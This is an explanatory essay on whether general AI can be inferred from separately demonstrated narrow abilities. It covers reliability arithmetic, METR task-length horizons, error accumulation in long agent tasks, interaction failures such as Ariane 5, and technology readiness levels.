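# Inferring the Feasibility of General AI from Separately Demonstrated Abilities

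## The inference from separate abilities to a general system

For most of its history, artificial intelligence (AI) has meant programs that do one thing, such as play chess or read chest X-rays. Researchers call these narrow systems. A program that reads X-rays can't produce anything useful when shown a chessboard. A general system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be a single system that can do most of the cognitive work people do, including unfamiliar tasks and long jobs that need several abilities at once. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, describes the aim as a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks "in a coordinated fashion", and that coordination is important.

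AI systems have matched or beaten people at many separate tasks. Some forecasters conclude from this that a general system is feasible, or close. Engineers in other fields reason the same way when they judge from a working engine and a working wing whether they have an aircraft.

### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A general system needs abilities A1, A2, …, An.
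2. For each of these abilities, someone has demonstrated a system that has it.
3. Therefore one system with all of A1 to An is feasible.

Premise 1 assumes that somebody can list the skills that make up general intelligence, but people disagree about whether it is a set of skills at all. Premise 2 relies heavily on the names of tests. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) points out that researchers name their tests after the skills they hope to measure. Programs had beaten human scores on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", but they could score well on many of those tests by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. Although today's models read far better than the ones Mitchell had in mind, a test score still shows performance on that test, and the general ability in the test's title is an interpretation of the score.

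Few people argue for the conclusion this bluntly. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, came fairly close at a conference in Panama City in March 2024, when he said that human-level AGI within three to eight years seemed "quite plausible". According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he offered three lines of evidence. The first was the futurist Ray Kurzweil's projection, from exponential trends in technology, that AGI would be achievable in 2029. The second was the rapid improvement of large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. The third was his own project, OpenCog Hyperon, a software framework for combining different kinds of AI systems, each covering some element of human cognition. Goertzel expected language models to be one of several components of AGI rather than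 to reach it alone.

The neurologist Steven Novella replied within the week in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). He gave little weight to the trends, because airliners have not got faster in fifty years and the hydrogen economy never arrived despite confident talk of exponential progress. He took the stitching argument more seriously. He accepted that AGI in silicon is possible and called the approach viable, since he thinks brains work in roughly that way. But he wrote that nobody knew whether linking many narrow systems would produce general intelligence or "just be a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel". He guessed that AGI would take 20 to 30 years. He is a self-described non-expert and the field has moved fast since, but his doubt about linking doesn't depend on that estimate.

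Goertzel's own account of narrow AI makes the worry sharper. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he describes a narrow system as one that typically needs some human reprogramming when the context changes even a little. Joining a program to other programs *is* a change of context, because its inputs now come from a neighbour's output and no longer from the data its designers prepared. So on his definition the parts would need rework at every join. Perhaps Hyperon could do that rework. In that case the case for feasibility rests on Hyperon, and the list of demonstrated abilities carries much less of it. (To his credit, Goertzel told the conference that he could be wrong.)

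*AGI Systems*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning engineering, makes the same point more generally, arguing that AGI depends mainly on systems integration, not on an algorithmic breakthrough. The chapter also lists things its authors thought current models lacked, including causal reasoning and persistent memory. That list is now dated, but even at the time it fit poorly with the thesis, because engineers can't integrate a part that nobody has. The exception is if integration is itself supposed to produce the missing part, but then the argument no longer relies on premise 2.

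### What "feasible" can mean

The conclusion that general AI is feasible can mean three quite different things. A system is feasible in principle if the laws of nature permit it. It is technically feasible if people could build it with known methods and resources they could obtain. It is feasible by a date if people will probably have it built and working by then. A forecast for 2040 can come true even though the system is not technically feasible today, if someone finds the missing method in 2035. A forecaster who starts from what the laws of nature permit still has to argue for the steps between that and a predicted year.

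van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accuse the AI field of exactly this slide: from the theoretical possibility of explaining cognition as computation, to the practical feasibility of building it, to its arrival in the short term as an inevitability. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

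People often cite the human brain as evidence that general AI is possible. The brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so physics permits general intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch extended this argument to computers in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical process in as much detail as one likes. In the same essay he declared that the field had, as of 2012, made no progress in six decades. The two views are consistent because his argument about physics assumes a computer with "enough time and memory". Technical feasibility is the question of whether anyone can get that much time and memory and write the program.

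In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) bases a version of the argument on emulating the brain. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that emulating it will produce AI. It concludes that there will be AI before long, barring a disaster or a decision to hold back. The existence of brains supports the first premise, but the second is a forecast about neuroscience and computing and needs separate evidence. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not before 2100, and said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades.

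The brain's origin might be stronger evidence that general AI is feasible than its existence alone. If blind evolution could produce intelligence, the argument goes, engineers should be able to as well. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a comparison with birds and bats, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced it, however hard the process was. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would observe the same thing. The observation alone therefore can't show that intelligence was easy to evolve.

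Shulman and Bostrom also estimated that simulating the nervous systems of the evolutionary past within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10^16. A more efficient search might reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but they could not say how many. They did conclude that the evolutionary record should somewhat raise confidence in human-level AI. They relied on much more than the existence of brains, including the timing of evolutionary steps and abilities that evolved more than once.

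Arguments against the technical feasibility of general AI haven't settled the question either. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition may be computation, but claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a human-like system by learning from human behaviour. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data pairing situations with what people do in them, and who looks for a program of limited size that picks human behaviours noticeably better than chance. They argue that this task is NP-hard, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast as the problem grows.

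Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replied that the proof works only if the data can follow any pattern. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for instance, must follow the rules of chess. He added that the same mathematics would apply if "AGI" were replaced with "image recognition", so the proof would also rule out something machines had learned years earlier. This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. It doesn't show that AGI is achievable, and Guerzhoy says explicitly that nobody has proved that. Rapaport similarly argues that Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who make a different impossibility argument, have shown at most that AGI is out of reach of current mathematical techniques.

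Technical feasibility is therefore a question of evidence, and the brain and narrow AI systems provide different kinds. The brain shows that a single object can have all the human abilities, but not how to build one. We know how to build each narrow system, but that tells us nothing about combining the abilities. Even together, the two kinds of evidence don't show how to build a system with all the abilities, though it is easy to feel that they do.

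### Skills and modules

In the premises, "ability" can mean either a skill or a module. A skill is an ability that testers measure by performance, whatever produces it. Translating French is a skill of a language model, but the model has no separate translation part that an engineer could remove. A module is a distinct part of a system that passes its output to other parts. *AGI Systems* gives the example of ChatGPT, where a language model can use web search to find current prices and a code interpreter to calculate statistics. The code interpreter is a module, so engineers can replace it without changing the language model.

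The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the field has no widely accepted definition of "capability"; researchers observe what a system does in many contexts and form an impression of what it can do. Tools complicate this further, since a model with a web browser can do things that the same model can't do without one. Researchers can't simply take a list of components from the brain either, because, as *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) observed, brain modules generally don't match the components AI researchers use.

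The distinction between skills and modules matters because the evidence for premise 2 is mostly evidence of skills, while much of the conclusion's appeal comes from picturing the abilities as modules. If Alice's program translates and Bob's program recognises faces, and both are modules with clean inputs and outputs, an engineer can at least start connecting them. But if the two skills are inside separately trained networks, no one can extract and combine them. An engineer has to wrap each whole network as a module, or train a new network to do both and risk weakening either skill.

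### The gap between "each" and "all"

"For every ability there is a system that has it" does not entail "there is a system that has every ability". If H(S, A) means "system S has ability A", then ∀A ∃S H(S, A) does not entail ∃S ∀A H(S, A). Every lock on a street has a key that opens it, but it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock.

The conclusion is only about what is *feasible*, as a defender can fairly point out, but two things can each be possible without being possible together. A manufacturer can make a tent that weighs under a kilogram and another that sleeps eight, but whether it can make one tent that does both depends on the fabric and poles.

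If the list of abilities is expert chess, protein-structure prediction and conversation, three existing kinds of system make Premise 2 true. A chess engine receives a board position and returns a move with a numerical evaluation. A protein-structure predictor receives a sequence of amino acids and returns the likely positions of the atoms. A language model receives text and returns text. However, the engine can't converse and the predictor can't play chess. A language model may play passable chess, but the engine's victories are no evidence that it can.

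A simple way to combine the abilities is to run all three programs on one computer and add a small router that sends board positions to the engine, sequences to the predictor and everything else to the language model. The result is a single system with every ability on the list. If it counts as a general system, the conclusion follows with almost no further argument.

The router isn't what anyone meant by a general system, because it can't do jobs that need two abilities at once. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a person who plays a game of chess, works out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later draws on the episode when writing a novel. The router can't do this because the chess engine outputs only a move and a number, which contain no information about the opponent, and the language model never received the game. The same problem arises if a biologist wants to know which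 of forty proteins a new compound is likely to bind. The system would have to read the literature, choose which structures to predict, spot a prediction too uncertain to rely on, change the plan and write up the result. The structure predictor only makes the predictions, and the chess engine does none of this work, even though someone might have counted its long lookahead as "planning" under premise 2.

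If A1 to An are abilities that a system exercises one at a time, premise 2 may well be true, but premise 1 is incomplete, because a general system needs more than those abilities. Adding the ability to use the others together on a job nobody specified in advance improves premise 1, but premise 2 then requires a demonstration of that ability too. Such a demonstration would test the whole system on whole jobs, which would make the inference from separate abilities largely unnecessary.

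Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) uses customer-service work to argue that impressive language processing in one system and impressive perception in another do not show that anyone can integrate the two to automate a job that involves both. Jobs often combine tasks, as when a waiter brings the food and also chats with the customer. Brundage suggested modeling the interactions between abilities as positive where one ability strengthens another and negative where combining them in one system reduces performance. The proposal had no measurements behind it yet, but it correctly identified these interactions as the unknown.

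*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) sets out a battery of low-level requirements for how a system predicts signals. Each requirement is attainable individually, but the authors knew of no system that met all of them at once without relying on knowledge of the tests. This example from within AI is only modest evidence against inferring a combined system from separate abilities, because engineers can pass the whole battery by designing around it, and the authors don't claim that passing would amount to general intelligence.

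Each demonstration of a narrow ability removes one way that the project of building general AI could fail. For example, a general system that recognises objects, among other things, can be built only if object recognition is possible. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites a body of scholarship on which success at narrow benchmarks is not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence. As a claim about feasibility, that seems too strong, although the demonstrations do not show that nothing else can go wrong.

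### What could close the gap

Four further things would have to hold before separate demonstrations supported a claim about the whole.

A single system has to reach all the required levels of ability under one set of conditions. Brundage preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, because a result depends on the hardware, the training data and the amount of human tuning behind it. One record may come from an enormous computing cluster and another from months of adjustment by specialists.

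For separate abilities to work together, each part must produce something the next part can use. *AGI Systems* describes three obstacles to joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning programs: the networks handle continuous numbers while the reasoners handle discrete symbols, the two run best on different hardware, and the usual training method can't pass corrections back through a symbolic step. AlphaGeometry did combine the two. A neural network guided the search while a symbolic engine verified the proofs, and together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Geometry suits this combination because a formal language of points and lines gives both parts the same objects to work on. Even when parts are well connected, each can still make errors, which limits how often the whole chain succeeds.

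The need to share resources is easy to overlook when abilities are demonstrated separately. Two programs that each need all of a machine's memory can't run on it at the same time, and a job with a deadline has to divide its hours among all its steps. When one network holds several skills, they share a limited number of parameters, and training that improves one skill can damage another.

Finally, a general system needs a controller to choose which ability to use, detect when a result looks wrong, and decide when to stop. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) argued that this system-level control was largely missing, and that separately developed subsystems might need complete redesigns before they could work together. The 2019 roadmap was more optimistic, setting a five-year milestone at which builders would work out which capabilities a system needs,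 then select and configure off-the-shelf components. Attaching search and a code interpreter to a language model somewhat resembles this approach, with the model as the controller.

By December 2026, the example of three separate programs is partly out of date. Single general-purpose models write software, prove theorems, interpret images and hold conversations, which once required a different system for each. Most of these skills came from training one model very broadly, and only some from attaching modules. Where one model demonstrably has several abilities, nobody needs to infer "all" from "each", because the combination can be observed directly. Working as agents, which take many steps and use tools, such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Goertzel and Novella were arguing about whether linked narrow systems would add up to a general one,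 but much of the field took a different approach. It remains an open question whether the abilities inside one model keep working together over long, unfamiliar jobs, where an early mistake can spoil later work and nobody has prepared the task in advance.

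## How success rates and failures combine when parts are joined

The chance that an early mistake spoils a long job depends on the number of steps, the reliability of each one, and whether anything catches the mistake in time. Reliability engineers worked out this arithmetic for machines decades before anyone applied it to AI agents.

### The product rule

Suppose a job has n steps and fails if any one of them fails. Write A1 for the event that step 1 succeeds, A2 for the event that step 2 does, and so on. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

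P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × … × P(An given A1, …, An−1)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds once all the steps before it have. If the steps are independent, so that success at some steps doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is p1 × p2 × … × pn, where pi is the success rate of step i on its own. This is the product rule, and when every step has the same rate p, it gives p^n.

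Ten parts that each work 95% of the time make a system that works about 60% of the time. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. A test of a single step might easily miss the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but over a hundred steps it determines whether the system usually works.

Demonstrating parts separately shows how often each one works, but not how often it works when the others do. A system that needs all ten of its parts, each working 95% of the time, can work as much as 95% of the time if the parts all fail on the same occasions (during a power cut, say), or as little as 50% of the time if no two ever fail together. This range assumes that each part still works 95% of the time inside the system, which has to be measured there.

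Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) applies the same multiplication to production. The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts were working. In Kremer's production function, output is proportional to q1 × q2 × … × qn, where each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. Because the qualities multiply, a careful worker adds most when the other workers are careful too.

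The same goes for the parts of a machine. If nine parts each work 95% of the time, improving the tenth from 90% to 99% raises the whole from 57% to 62%. If the nine each work only 70% of the time, the same improvement raises the whole from 3.6% to 4.0%, which hardly anyone would notice. So a system can stay nearly useless while its parts get much better, then improve quickly once the last weak parts do. A forecaster who watches only complete jobs could fail to expect that quick improvement.

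Kremer also assumed that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several careless ones. That assumption is less plausible for software, because software is easy to copy and one copy can check another's work.

### Checking, and failures with a common cause

If a job has twenty independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed about 36% of the time. Adding a checker that catches 90% of the errors and repairs them before the next step begins cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 0.5%. The chance of finishing the job then rises to about 90%, even though each step still succeeds only 95% of the time before checking. This is the main reason to distrust a forecast that long jobs are hopeless when it is based on multiplying raw success rates.

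The calculation overstates how much the checker helps, though, because it assumes that every repair works, that checking takes no time or resources, and that the checker never changes a step that was already right. It also assumes that errors can be undone, as they can in a draft but not in a sent payment.

When parts tend to fail at the same time, a system that needs every part to work becomes more reliable, but one that relies on backups becomes less reliable. Two backups that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they always fail together.

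A language model that reviews its own work may miss some of its own errors every time. Suppose it makes an error on 5% of steps, and one in twenty of those errors is of a kind it never recognises. Repeated checks can remove the other nineteen, but the error rate per step can't fall below 0.25%. This limits the chance of completing a twenty-step job without error to about 95%, and a two-hundred-step job to about 61%. A test run, a proof checker or a different kind of model may help more than another review by the same model, because it is less likely to miss the same errors.

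### How long a job can AI agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how reliably agents complete tasks of different lengths. Its staff run each agent six times on each of a large set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, they pay skilled professionals to do the same work and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. An agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

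*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, but grew at about the same rate.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she already thought that forecast looked too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

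*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's newest update, dated 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, compared with seven months in the 2025 paper. Models remained weaker on work that required judgement. For instance, METR staff asked them to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

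The trend is more certain than any single horizon. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it announced its larger task set in January, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

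A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

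A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits how much retrying can help. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, five tries would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But with about a third of the tasks out of reach, more tries can't raise the share solved much above two-thirds, even if someone can recognise a correct answer.

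### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. If a task is measured in the minutes a person would need for it, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, however far it has already got. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/T), where T is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

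This is the product rule in continuous form. Ord derived it by treating a task as a long series of equal subtasks that must all succeed, each with the same independent chance of failure. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that agents fail on long tasks because these have more subtasks and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

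Human success rates did not fit the curve. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the predicted rate is less than 1%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, apparently because he halved the success rate with each doubling of the time, whereas his model squares it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might mix people of different ability.

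In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Another analyst had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard stays constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord found this convincing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, though he noted that METR's own log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull.

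The choice of curve hardly matters near 50% and matters enormously for dependable work. The table takes an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and calculates what each curve implies. (The log-logistic also has a slope parameter, here set to 1.)

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 35% |
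| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes | 33% |

METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A 99% horizon calculated from a 50% horizon depends mostly on the curve chosen for the calculation.

### Does the hazard really fall?

The hazard can fall with task length across a set of tasks even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Success across the whole set drops by about 28% over the first hour of task length but by only 7% between ten and eleven hours, because nearly all the successes at those lengths come from easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

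Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no log-logistic or Weibull horizon curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task. This removes the main support for Ord's revised view, but it doesn't restore the case for a constant hazard.

Repeated runs contain more information. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of one task will usually agree, as GPT-5's did. Zhao used this agreement to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, and found no evidence in METR's data of a falling hazard. Using pairs of runs from separate batches, the estimates suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data release, and for three of the five that allowed this comparison in the newer one. This result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks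 with measured human times. Interpreting these estimates as hazards also requires assuming that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data can't establish because each task has only one length.

### Watching errors accumulate

Controlled experiments can vary the length of a task and score every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) begins with an optimistic consequence of the product rule, that a gain in accuracy that looks negligible on a single-step test can multiply the length of task a model can finish. If step accuracy is a constant p and the model makes no repairs, it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At s = 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693.

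Their experiment removed any need for planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models were also much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added them, which makes this a small but clean case of two demonstrated abilities that do worse in combination.

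Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the hazard wasn't constant. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did on later turns, even though they scored each turn separately and didn't penalise it for an inherited wrong total. They called this self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length, but no less affected by their own past mistakes.

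Letting the models reason before answering fixed it. Qwen3 models trained to do so kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. A separate test measured the longest sum each model could complete in one turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to about 99.95%, so a gap of about 0.04 percentage points per step produced a fivefold difference in length.

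Reasoning hasn't removed every effect of task length. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds the next. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. Across 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 (72%) when they were the first half of a longer one. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

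On Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models process). On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half. If the error rate within a run were constant or falling, the chance of completing 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. Qwen3-8B was on average 50 to 63 percentage points below that, which is evidence against a constant or falling rate. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the rest as a new task, the error rate returned to the level of a short task.

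The result comes from two fairly small open models doing artificial arithmetic, and a leading model would probably need far longer chains to show the same loss, if it showed it at all. It still bears directly on the inference from separate abilities, because the product rule assumes that a part's success rate measured alone also holds inside the whole, and here the rate changed although the part's content didn't. A practical remedy is to split the job into pieces and check the value at each join, provided that something can verify it.

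### Failures that need a combination

Some failures appear only when two parts or conditions occur together, so even thorough tests of each part alone will miss them. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Suppose that each part works 99% of the time and each pair has an independent 1% chance of clashing. The system would work 90% of the time without clashes, but only 58% of the time with them. If the parts stand in a line and each can clash only with its neighbours, there are only nine pairs that can clash, and the system works 83% of the time. This is a good reason to keep connections few, and it is why some engineers grade the readiness of connections separately from that of components.

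Software failures usually depend on only a few conditions, even when many combinations are possible. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. Of these failures, 67% needed only one condition, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. They compared this with earlier studies of other systems. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed the flaw in 97% of the 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

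These results make testing manageable. A program with 20 inputs of 10 values each has 10^20 possible settings, but a single test exercises many combinations at once. About 180 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, and perhaps 20,000 can cover every group of four. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, calls the pattern the "interaction rule" and recommends testing all combinations of up to four to six factors.

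The rule is a pattern in the failures that people found and recorded, and the researchers who proposed it warned that it may not hold for software that depends on the order of events. That warning seems to apply to most AI agents, since each action changes what they see next. The rule is also harder to apply to learned systems. A tester of ordinary software can divide an input into a few classes and treat the values in each class alike, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for all the sentences or photographs a neural network might receive. Programmers also write explicit conditions, usually with a few variables in each, which may be why so few variables trigger most bugs, but training doesn't have to produce conditions of that kind.

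Part of the idea probably carries over. Zhao's length effect appeared when only one condition changed, and anyone who varied the length while holding the steps fixed would have found it. So testing an AI system under pairs of conditions is likely to find many failures. But the evidence doesn't support being confident that few failures remain once a system passes those tests.

### A proven part in a new rocket

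Counting triggering conditions can also make an interaction look simpler than it was. Kuhn and colleagues list the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501 as a failure with a single trigger, a horizontal velocity higher than that of earlier rockets. But the faulty part had worked on those rockets, and it failed because it was reused in a new one.

Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and motion, came from Ariane 4 with largely the same software. One routine, used to align the system before launch, had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never reached that limit while the routine was running, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal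 velocity much faster, and the conversion failed.

The unit shut down. Its backup ran identical software on the same data and had failed in the same way a moment earlier, so the redundancy that would have protected against a broken wire didn't protect against this error. The main unit then sent diagnostic data. The flight computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

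The engineers had deliberately protected some conversions against overflow and left others unprotected to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin of safety made overflow impossible in the unprotected conversions, which was correct for Ariane 4. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that nobody had tested the system with Ariane 5's expected trajectory, although such a test could have revealed the fault before the flight. People had taken the record of successful flights as evidence that the part was reliable in general, when it was evidence only of how the part performed under Ariane 4's conditions.

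### When a better part makes a worse whole

Improving one module can also make the whole system worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that when one machine-learning model passes its output to others, improving the first can make the later ones perform worse. They found these "self-defeating improvements" in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras.

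The simplest mechanism is compensation. If a distance estimator always reads two metres too far, a detector trained on its output will learn to allow for that. If engineers then correct the estimator, the allowance becomes an error. They can fix this by retraining the detector on the new output, so it is mainly a nuisance.

Wu and colleagues showed that the harm can persist after retraining, which is harder to explain. Their general explanation is that the models are entangled, so the error of the whole isn't a simple sum of separate errors. Hypothetically, a new distance estimator might have a lower average error because it is much better on roads and buildings, but blur the outlines of distant pedestrians slightly more than the old one did. Its average error would then be a poor guide to its usefulness to the detector, which needs those outlines and can't recover the missing information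 through retraining.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a more recent case, a system for detecting faked medical images that revises itself in rounds, accepting proposed changes that pass a check. In one configuration, it accepted seven changes in a single round, each safe on its own. Together they reversed the balance between the detector's two kinds of error, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten further rounds did not restore it. Testing each change alone covers none of the 120 possible combinations of two or more.

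## Readiness scales for components, connections and systems

Ariane 5's inertial reference system had a good flight record from another rocket. Engineers use readiness scales to state which tests a technology has passed and under what conditions. This makes it harder to mistake a record in one setting for a record in another.

NASA devised the best-known of these scales, the technology readiness level (TRL), in the 1970s. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces its spread. NASA published a seven-step version in 1989 and a nine-step one in 1995, and from 2001 the US Department of Defense required TRLs in all its new procurement programmes. Oil companies and aircraft makers now use them too.

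### The nine levels

| TRL | What engineers have done | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | On paper |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application | On paper |
| 3 | Shown by experiment that the critical function works | Laboratory |
| 4 | Shown that a component, or a rough assembly of components, works | Laboratory |
| 5 | Shown that the component or assembly works in harder conditions | Relevant environment |
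| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system or subsystem | Relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system | Operational environment |
| 8 | Finished the system and qualified it by test | Expected conditions of use |
| 9 | Used the finished system successfully | Actual use |

A "relevant" environment simulates real conditions or comes close to them. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Commission, groups the levels by environment: the laboratory up to level 4, simulated conditions at 5 and 6, and real conditions from 7 to 9.

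At level 4, for example, a camera designed to find cracks in railway track picks them out in sample rails on a bench. At level 5 the engineers shake it, wet it and dim the light to imitate a moving train in bad weather. At level 6 they test a prototype inspection wagon instead of the camera alone, running it on a test track with the camera and its own computer, lamps and power supply on board. At level 7 the prototype runs on a working line among ordinary trains. The finished wagon passes the railway's qualification tests at level 8, and by level 9 it has done the job in regular service.

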